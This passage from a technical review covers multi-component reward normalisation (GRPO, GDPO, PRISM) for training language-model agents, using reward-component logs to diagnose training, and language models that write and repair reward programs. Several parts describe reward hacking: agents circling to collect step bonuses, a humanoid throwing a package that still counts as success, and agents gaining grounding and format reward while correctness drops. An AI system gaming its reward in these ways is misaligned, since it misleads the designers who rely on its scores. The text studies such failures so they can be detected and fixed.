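| Correct and short | +1.10 | +1.22 | +1.06 | +2.07 |
| Correct but too long | −0.85 | −2.78 | +0.06 | +0.11 |
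| Wrong but short | −0.85 | −0.72 | −0.94 | −1.82 |

With the ordinary length reward, GDPO discourages the long correct answer far more than the wrong ones. Only one answer in the group breaks the length limit, so the standard deviation of the length reward is small, and dividing by it greatly magnifies the penalty for that answer. This may be why GDPO kept overlong answers rare. The condition puts the correct answer back ahead of the wrong ones under both methods.

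The next table shows how the conditioned reward changed the AIME results of the 7-billion-parameter model, which had scored 55.4% before training.

| Method | Ordinary length reward | Conditioned length reward |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.2%, 2.1% too long | 53.3%, 29.2% too long |
| GDPO | 53.1%, 0.2% too long | 57.7%, 12.3% too long |

Only GDPO with the conditioned reward improved on the untrained model. With GRPO, the condition didn't raise accuracy on any of the other four tests. The condition also made the effect of changing the weights more predictable. As the researchers lowered the weight on length, the share of overlong answers rose steadily instead of erratically.

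### When a component barely varies

The same magnification happens whenever a component is nearly constant within a group. Suppose a coding agent makes four attempts, two of which succeed, and one of the successes loses 0.01 for being slow. With a plain sum, both successes get advantages of about +0.9. With GDPO and equal weights, the slow success gets −0.63, so it is penalized more than the failures, which get −0.37. Efficiency bonuses already had this kind of influence in groups where every rollout succeeded, and GDPO extends it to groups with failures.

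Making the penalty smaller doesn't help, since the division removes its scale. The designer has to lower the weight applied after the division instead. A weight of 0.25 on efficiency would give the slow success an advantage of +0.49.

*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* relies on a small constant in the denominator to stabilize components that hardly vary. This works when every rollout gets the same score, because the component then contributes 0. But in the coding example, the standard deviation is 0.005, or 5,000 times a typical constant of 0.000001, so adding the constant makes no practical difference.

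GDPO also magnifies small differences that come from grading errors. Wang and colleagues proved that, when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the minimum noise in its estimated gradient is inversely proportional to the reward variance, other things being equal. Halving the standard deviation therefore quadruples this minimum. Their proof covers a single reward, but GDPO divides every component in the same way.

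### Verma's four failed runs

Verma tried separate normalisation on the search agent with the five-part reward, and none of the four runs did better than the gated sum.

| Run | What Verma changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Normalised all five components separately | Failed; no scores reported |
| G2 | Used components for search strategy | Crashed or became unstable; no scores reported |
| G3 | Put the strategy components behind a gate | Ran out of memory near step 213, with no learning |
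| G4 | Used a reward called "budgeted marginal utility" | No learning by about step 250 |

Verma also calls the method GDPO, but says the name stands for Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization and the method is different from Nvidia's. The same chapter describes it as a published method and doesn't mention the batch step. The runs may therefore not test Nvidia's version.

Verma blames correlation between the components. An agent that searches well tends to give better answers, support them better and make more searches, so its scores for correctness, grounding and cost move together. According to Verma, normalising these scores separately produces conflicting gradients that partly cancel.

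Two rewards that rise together reinforce each other, but a penalty that rises with success can cancel the reward for succeeding. Suppose success earns 1 and each search carries a penalty of 0.1. Two rollouts succeed after three searches each, and two fail after one search each. A plain sum favours the successes, which total 0.7 each, over the failures, which total −0.1 each. GDPO with equal weights gives each success +0.87 for correctness and −0.87 for its searches, and gives each failure the reverse. These cancel, so the agent learns nothing from the group. If a penalty for repeated searches also fell on the two successes, training would favour the failures.

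This fits Verma's note that the correctness signal was "diluted" in G4. A larger weight on correctness might have prevented the dilution, but Verma's chapter on these runs doesn't give the weights. Verma calls the four runs a clean negative result, but that is too strong because two have no scores and one ran out of memory. The gated sum that the four runs failed to beat also used Clip-Cov, and the chapter doesn't say whether they did too.

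The result was the opposite for another search agent. In *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging*, the reward combined F1 with two bonuses of 0.1 each, one for sending several queries at once and one for notes that contained the right answer. The table shows average accuracy on seven sets of questions.

| Model | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Base | 40.3% | 42.2% |
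| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 38.4% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 40.3% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.0% | 42.2% |

So separate normalisation can work for agents that search over several turns. The most likely reason for the difference is that this reward had no penalty for searching and gave the bonuses only if the answer was at least partly right, so its components rarely conflicted. The paper's explanation is that the easy bonus for multiple queries dominated the plain sum. That is hard to reconcile with the formula, because a bonus of 0.1 is small beside an F1 of up to 1, and GDPO gives it more weight. The gain may instead come from the bonus for good notes, which was just as small in the plain sum and is closely tied to finding the answer.

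Separate normalisation made an even bigger difference in the image-captioning experiments by Ye, Saveris and colleagues. They rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for accuracy, completeness and good writing, each on a continuous scale. On a test of accuracy and completeness, the model scored 43.3 before training, 52.0 after training with separate normalisation, and 38.0 after training with a plain sum. The plain sum also led to captions less than half as long. A short caption contains fewer mistakes, so the model may have raised its accuracy score at the expense of completeness.

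### Separate policies instead of separate scores

GDPO still adds the normalised components together before it updates the model. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* that the components therefore still interfere with each other, which produces a compromise that serves none of them well. Their alternative, PRISM, trains a separate policy (a version of the model's behaviour) for each reward, plus one negative policy that learns what bad answers look like, whichever reward they fail on.

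The policies share one language model. Each has its own prefix, a short set of trainable numbers placed after the question. To choose the next token, the software runs the model once with each prefix and combines the resulting scores for every possible token:

score = α_1 × score_1 + α_2 × score_2 + … − γ × negative score

Each weight α sets the importance of one reward, and γ sets the strength of the negative policy. The sum of the α's minus γ must equal 1. In one test with three rewards, the α's were 0.55, 0.25 and 0.25, and γ was 0.05. A user can change these weights after training, which isn't possible with GDPO. But three rewards require four calculations for every token, although the hardware can do them in parallel.

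The table shows the share of answers to science questions that were both correct and in the right format.

| Model | Test | Plain sum | GDPO | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | ScienceQA | 54.0% | 58.0% | 68.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | GPQA | 6.3% | 8.7% | 28.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | ScienceQA | 76.3% | 76.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | GPQA | 21.2% | 21.4% | 25.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | ScienceQA | 83.6% | 82.8% | 84.1% |
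| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | GPQA | 27.5% | 26.8% | 28.6% |

PRISM came first in every comparison, but its large gains on the DeepSeek model came mostly from formatting. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, 81% of its answers were well formatted, compared with 26% for GDPO, while its accuracy was only 33%, compared with 28%. Liang and colleagues also report an overall lead of 8.0 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, but one of the averages behind that figure doesn't match its underlying scores. Correcting it reduces the lead to about 2.6 points.

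GDPO did no better than a plain sum on the two Qwen models, but it was clearly better at tool calling, where it raised correct formatting from 64.4% to 93.8% and strict accuracy from 27.8% to 36.4%. PRISM scored 95.2% and 36.2% on the same two measures. The best evidence of interference comes from an experiment in which Liang and colleagues started with a correctness reward and added format and length rewards one at a time. Accuracy at tool calling fell with GDPO but stayed nearly the same with PRISM. Accuracy also held up with the plain sum, but the model learned format and length poorly.

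These comparisons may underrate GDPO, because Liang and colleagues may have tested a weaker version of it. In their formula, the last step normalises within each group, whereas GDPO normalises across the batch. If their code does the same, that step turns ±1.41 back into ±0.71 and erases the distinction GDPO is meant to preserve.

PRISM doesn't remove interference completely either, because every reward still updates the shared model. Only the negative policy is confined to its own prefix. When Liang and colleagues replaced the separate positive policies with a shared one, strict tool-calling accuracy fell by 1.8 points.

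### When to separate and when to add

Separate normalisation is most useful when the components have unrelated scales, such as a fraction of tests passed and a language model's grade from 1 to 10, and when each varies substantially within most groups. Secondary components should count only when the answer is correct, or have small weights, so that they can't outweigh correctness. Verma recommends keeping correctness dominant and normalising a secondary component only if its variance would otherwise overwhelm the main reward.

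A plain sum is enough when the secondary components are meant to be minor. If a designer subtracts 0.01 for a slow solution, GDPO would discard the penalty's deliberately small size. Adding the components without dividing by the standard deviation, as Cursor does, keeps the penalty small in every group. With only one component, GDPO is GRPO with an extra rescaling across the batch.

Fixed weights may not suit all of training under either method. *SAW* (2026) tracked a plain sum of rewards on the same kind of tool-calling task and found that correctness levelled off early while format was still changing, so it proposes weights that change with the stage of training. *CorrGRPO* (2026) adjusts the normalisation for correlations between rewards, but when applied to GDPO's batch step, this adjustment multiplies every advantage in the batch by the same number, so it can't stop opposing components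 from cancelling.

GDPO has the same limitation as GRPO on long tasks. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains agents for multi-turn conversations, points out that GDPO combines the rewards from all turns into one score before normalising, so good and bad turns still get the same advantage.

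## Reading reward components to find what went wrong

A designer can look at reward components separately to find out why training went wrong, even when the training software adds them together for the update. The simplest way is to log the average of each component during training, which shows which ones rose and which fell. A more elaborate way is to train a model to predict how much of each reward component the agent will collect after a given action. These separate value estimates can show, for example, that a simulated car brakes to avoid a predicted crash penalty.

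Neither method proves that a component caused a behaviour. To test that, the designer has to retrain without the component, as Verma tried to do with the search agent. This takes at least one extra training run per component.

PyTorch's guide *Things to consider when debugging RL* recommends tracking each reward component because an agent may focus on whichever is easiest to increase. The advice is sensible, but the guide doesn't measure how much it helps.

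### A total that rises while correctness falls

Suppose a search agent's average total reward rises from 0.9 to 1.1 between two points in training, but the log of its reward components doesn't show the progress that the total suggests.

| Component | What earns it | Earlier average | Later average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1 for a right answer | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| Grounding | 0.5 if a retrieved passage supports the answer | 0.25 | 0.45 | +0.20 |
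| Format | 0.25 for readable output | 0.15 | 0.25 | +0.10 |
| Total | | 0.90 | 1.10 | +0.20 |

The combined reward for grounding and format rose from 0.4 to 0.7, which more than offset the fall in the correctness reward. The agent now gives supported answers 90% of the time instead of 50%, but fewer of its answers are right. A designer who saw this log might reduce the weight on grounding or reward it only when the answer is correct.

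However, the log alone isn't enough to conclude that the agent got worse. If each average comes from one batch of 16 tasks with eight rollouts each, the difference in correctness has a margin of error of about 0.12, or more if rollouts of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. The later tasks may also have been harder, for example because the software had dropped tasks the agent always solved. Or the agent may have started adding words to its answers, which lowers F1 even when the answers are right.

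The designer can settle these questions by testing both versions of the agent on the same held-out tasks, with the same limits, and grading the answers independently of the training reward. With 1,000 tasks, the margin of error falls to about 0.04, so a drop from 0.5 to 0.4 would be real. The designer would still have to retrain the agent without the grounding reward to find out whether that reward caused the drop.

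Correlated components can hide the problem. Suppose that 70% of supported answers and 30% of unsupported ones were right at the earlier point, for an overall 50%, and that these rates later fell to 42% and 22%, for an overall 40%. The agent has learned to find support for wrong answers too, but grounding still looks worth rewarding because supported answers are right much more often than unsupported ones at both points.

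The effects of reward components that rise together are also hard to separate. If the agent starts copying sentences from the passages into its answer tags, the grounding and format rewards both rise, and you can't tell from the log which one caused the copying.

A component's average doesn't show how strongly it affects training either. The format reward, for example, has no effect under GRPO once every rollout earns it. The designer should therefore log how much each component varies within groups, as well as its average.

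### Can a language model repair a reward?

*Eureka* (2023) provides the most direct evidence that component statistics help with repairs. In this study, a language model wrote reward code for simulated robots and revised it after each round of training using statistics on the separate components. When the researchers gave the model only periodic scores on the task itself, the average normalised score on one set of tasks fell by 28.6%. The experiment didn't test whether people would benefit in the same way.

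Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied automated repair in more detail in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*. They trained small neural networks, not language models, to move around simple grid worlds. In DoorKey-8×8, for example, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and it earns no reward until the end. The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a short program that added rewards along the way.

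PPO then trained the agent in a trial run of 500 episodes. If the agent succeeded less than 95% of the time, the language model received its own code, the average reward, the success rate and any automatic warnings, and revised the program. It could make up to three revisions before a full training run of 3,000 episodes.

The warnings compared the total reward with the success rate, as a designer would with a held-out test, and didn't use component logs. An average reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20% triggered a warning of reward hacking. If both were below 0.1, they triggered a warning that the added rewards were too weak. A third rule, for plateaus, needed more than 1,000 episodes, so it never applied to these trial runs.

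By reading the generated programs, Wang and colleagues identified two common faults and a rarer one:

- **Reward flooding:** small repeated payments outweigh the reward for finishing. One program paid 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time.
- **Misunderstanding the environment:** the program confuses the numbers that stand for actions, or relies on information that the environment doesn't provide. Programs written with full documentation passed automated checks for such errors.
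- **Weak rewards:** the added rewards are too small to guide the agent. This was rare and hard to distinguish from an ordinary training failure.

The table shows success rates averaged over 10 random seeds.

| Task | No added reward | First program | Repaired program | Reward written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
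| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The extra trial runs don't explain the large gains. With the same total of 4,500 episodes and no added reward, the agent reached only 4.7% on DoorKey-8×8 and 12.9% on KeyCorridor. But on LavaGap and FourRooms, it did best with no added reward.

### Informed and uninformed retries

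A language model might write a better program on its second attempt without any diagnosis. To test this, Wang and colleagues gave the model only the numbers, told it the results were suboptimal, and asked for an improved version. In another test, they also included a fixed list of common mistakes but left out the warnings specific to that run.

| Task | Numbers only | Numbers and list of mistakes | Numbers, list and warnings |
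|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 68.6% | 87.6% | 97.6% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.5% | 70.7% | 86.7% |

Informed retries clearly worked better than uninformed ones, but much of the benefit came from the fixed list. The additional gain from the warnings could be due to chance. On DoorKey-8×8, one of the ten seeds run without warnings had a 1% success rate, which pulled down the average. The other nine averaged about 97%.

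One repair on DoorKey-8×8 shows that the language model could fix a reward program without warnings. Its first program gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for every step spent holding the key. The agent's success rate in the trial run was 29%. The language model removed the per-step reward and adjusted the others, and the success rate rose to 67% and then 78% in later trials. After a final revision, it reached 99% in the full run, which was six times as long as a trial. None of the warnings applies at these success rates, so the language model must have relied on the code, the numbers and the list.

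Wang and colleagues then ran a stricter comparison, in which the language model had the full documentation and the list of mistakes from the start. They tested three language models on two tasks, with 10 pairs of runs for each combination. Each pair started from the same program and used the same training seed.

| Language model | Task | First program | Repaired program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
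| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

Five of the six averages rose, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A simpler search also did well, reaching 98.4% on DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7% on KeyCorridor with the same maximum number of model calls and episodes as the repair method. In this search, Haiku wrote two programs, revised the better one twice without warnings, and kept the best of the four.

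The original result of 86.7% on KeyCorridor may have been lucky. In reruns with the same default settings and three to five seeds, the average success rate ranged from 35% to 71%. In one of these small tests, removing the reward-hacking warning raised the success rate from 71% to 100%. Wang and colleagues suspect the warning was giving false alarms, though the difference could also be noise.

### When the diagnosis is wrong

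The warnings failed on HalfCheetah and Hopper, two tasks in which a simulated robot earns reward continuously for moving forward. These tasks have no yes-or-no measure of success, so the software recorded a success rate of zero. The zero success rate and average rewards of around 2,000 together triggered the reward-hacking warning in every round, and the language model deleted useful parts of the reward.

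After these repairs, the agent averaged 525 per episode on Hopper, compared with 882 when it trained on the standard reward for the same total number of episodes. On HalfCheetah, it earned 2,040 after the repairs, compared with 2,190 with the first program.

Wang and colleagues replaced the rule with one that checked whether the reward was falling or had stopped rising. This ended the false alarms but didn't clearly improve the results. Over six seeds, the agent earned 472 on Hopper and 2,215 on HalfCheetah.

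Numerical feedback can also miss failures that are obvious to anyone watching the agent. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) asked for a reward that would train a simulated humanoid to push a package gently to a target. The *Eureka* method produced an agent that threw the package, which still counted as success. Lee and colleagues argue that component statistics can look the same for quite different failures.

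Their system has a vision-language model watch videos of the agent, score each part of the task and describe what went wrong. On four humanoid tasks, its agents followed the instructions more closely than *Eureka*'s and succeeded about as often. The system also splits each task into parts before writing the reward, so the videos may not account for all of the improvement. For a search or coding agent, reading a sample of rollouts is the equivalent of watching the videos.

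### Separate predictions for each component

van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, used separate value estimates to speed up learning. In their version of the video game Ms. Pac-Man, every pellet, fruit and ghost has its own reward component and its own predictor. The agent adds up the predictions for each possible move and picks the move with the highest total.

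This agent scored 25,304 points, compared with 6,673 for the best earlier method and 15,693 for a human player. It also had detailed built-in knowledge of the game, so separate predictions don't account for the whole gain. But in a simpler fruit-collecting game, they clearly sped up learning with the same neural network.

The researchers also used the components to fix a version of the Ms. Pac-Man agent that reached about 10,000 points and then got worse. They found the fault by studying the agent's behaviour in its games. It had trouble finishing levels because the predicted penalties for meeting ghosts outweighed the points from the last few pellets. The separate predictions made this easy to correct, and scores kept rising after the researchers rescaled the two kinds.

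*Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025) describes a successor, Hybrid and Dynamic Policy Gradient, which handles continuous movements and changes the weights of the components during training.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) showed that the predictions in Hybrid Reward Architecture can mislead a designer. Each predictor estimates its own reward as if the agent will pursue only that reward from then on. In a small grid world, an agent next to some treasure walked into a wall instead of taking it. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode. If the agent waited, one predictor's estimate was based on the agent fetching some gold next, and another's on it taking the treasure next, so the sum counted both.

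Juozapaitis and colleagues instead predict each reward assuming the agent will keep choosing the action with the best total. They proved that these predictions converge to the correct values when the software can store a separate value for every situation and action.

To explain a choice between two actions, their software shows the difference in predicted reward for each component. It then finds the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. For example, if one action is better by 5, 3 and 1 on three components and worse by 4 and 2 on two others, the advantages of 5 and 3 are enough.

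In a spacecraft-landing game, this method showed that rewards for low speed and closeness to the landing pad determined nearly all the agent's decisions. The reward for landing safely and the penalty for crashing hardly mattered. The predictions from Hybrid Reward Architecture also revealed a training fault, because they were positive for components that could only be negative. The researchers traced this to small early errors from the optimiser that training then amplified. These cases illustrate how an expert could use the method, but the paper didn't test it on users.

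### What people learned from reward bars

Two other studies did test users. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, showed an agent playing a simple strategy game to 124 people with no training in AI. Some saw bars showing the predicted reward for each component, some saw maps of what the agent focused on, and others saw both or neither.

People who saw the bars described better how the agent made decisions, but only the group with both bars and maps did significantly better than the group with neither. The agent also wrongly predicted penalties for attacking friendly units even when it chose to attack enemies. Only eight people noticed this fault, and all eight had seen the bars. This is some evidence that separate components help people spot errors, although most people who saw the bars missed this one.

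The explanations didn't consistently help people predict the agent's next move. At three of the 14 decisions, the group shown both bars and maps made the worst predictions and the group shown neither made the best. Some participants said the amount of information was confusing.

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked 127 people in a driving game study and 159 in a Pac-Man study to work out what several agents prioritized most. Reward bars improved the answers in both games. For a driving agent that prioritized speed somewhat more than changing lanes, 44% to 55% of answers were right with the bars and 18% to 26% without them.

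The bars almost display the answer to this question, and Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have suited the task too well. People weren't more confident in their answers when they had the bars, so a designer's impression may be a poor guide to whether a display helps. Both studies measured participants' understanding and didn't ask them to repair a reward.

### Using value estimates to debug an agent

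*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) uses separate value estimates for each reward component to debug agents. It also introduces a measure of influence, which estimates how much the agent's choice of action would change if one component were missing. A component can be large but have little influence if the agent expects about the same amount of it from every action.

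They first checked whether the extra predictions harmed learning. On eight simulated control tasks, a simple version of the method did much worse than standard training. After two corrections to how the predictors learned, the method did slightly better than standard training on average.

They then gave three examples of diagnosis:

- In the spacecraft game, the predicted reward for landing stayed flat after touchdown. The simulator waited many steps before paying this reward, and nothing the agent could observe changed in the meantime. Adding a timer to its observations improved the prediction.
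- The agent sometimes predicted a positive reward from the crash penalty. Forcing this prediction to be negative made it easier to interpret but didn't improve learning.
- A walking robot tended to stand still early in training. The influence measure showed that the penalty for falling was dominating its decisions. The researchers started this penalty at 1% of its normal weight and raised it gradually, and the robot made more forward progress early in training over 10 trials.

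The walking robot is the best evidence here that separate estimates can lead to a useful repair, because the researchers measured learning before and after the change. But they chose the examples to illustrate the method and didn't compare it with ordinary trial and error. The agents also learned to do both tasks well without these repairs, so the repairs only made learning faster.

MacGlashan and colleagues note that the method is less informative when training uses the rewards that rollouts earn instead of predicted rewards. Standard GRPO works this way. A designer could train separate predictors for a GRPO agent, but the agent wouldn't use them to choose its actions, so they might not explain its choices.
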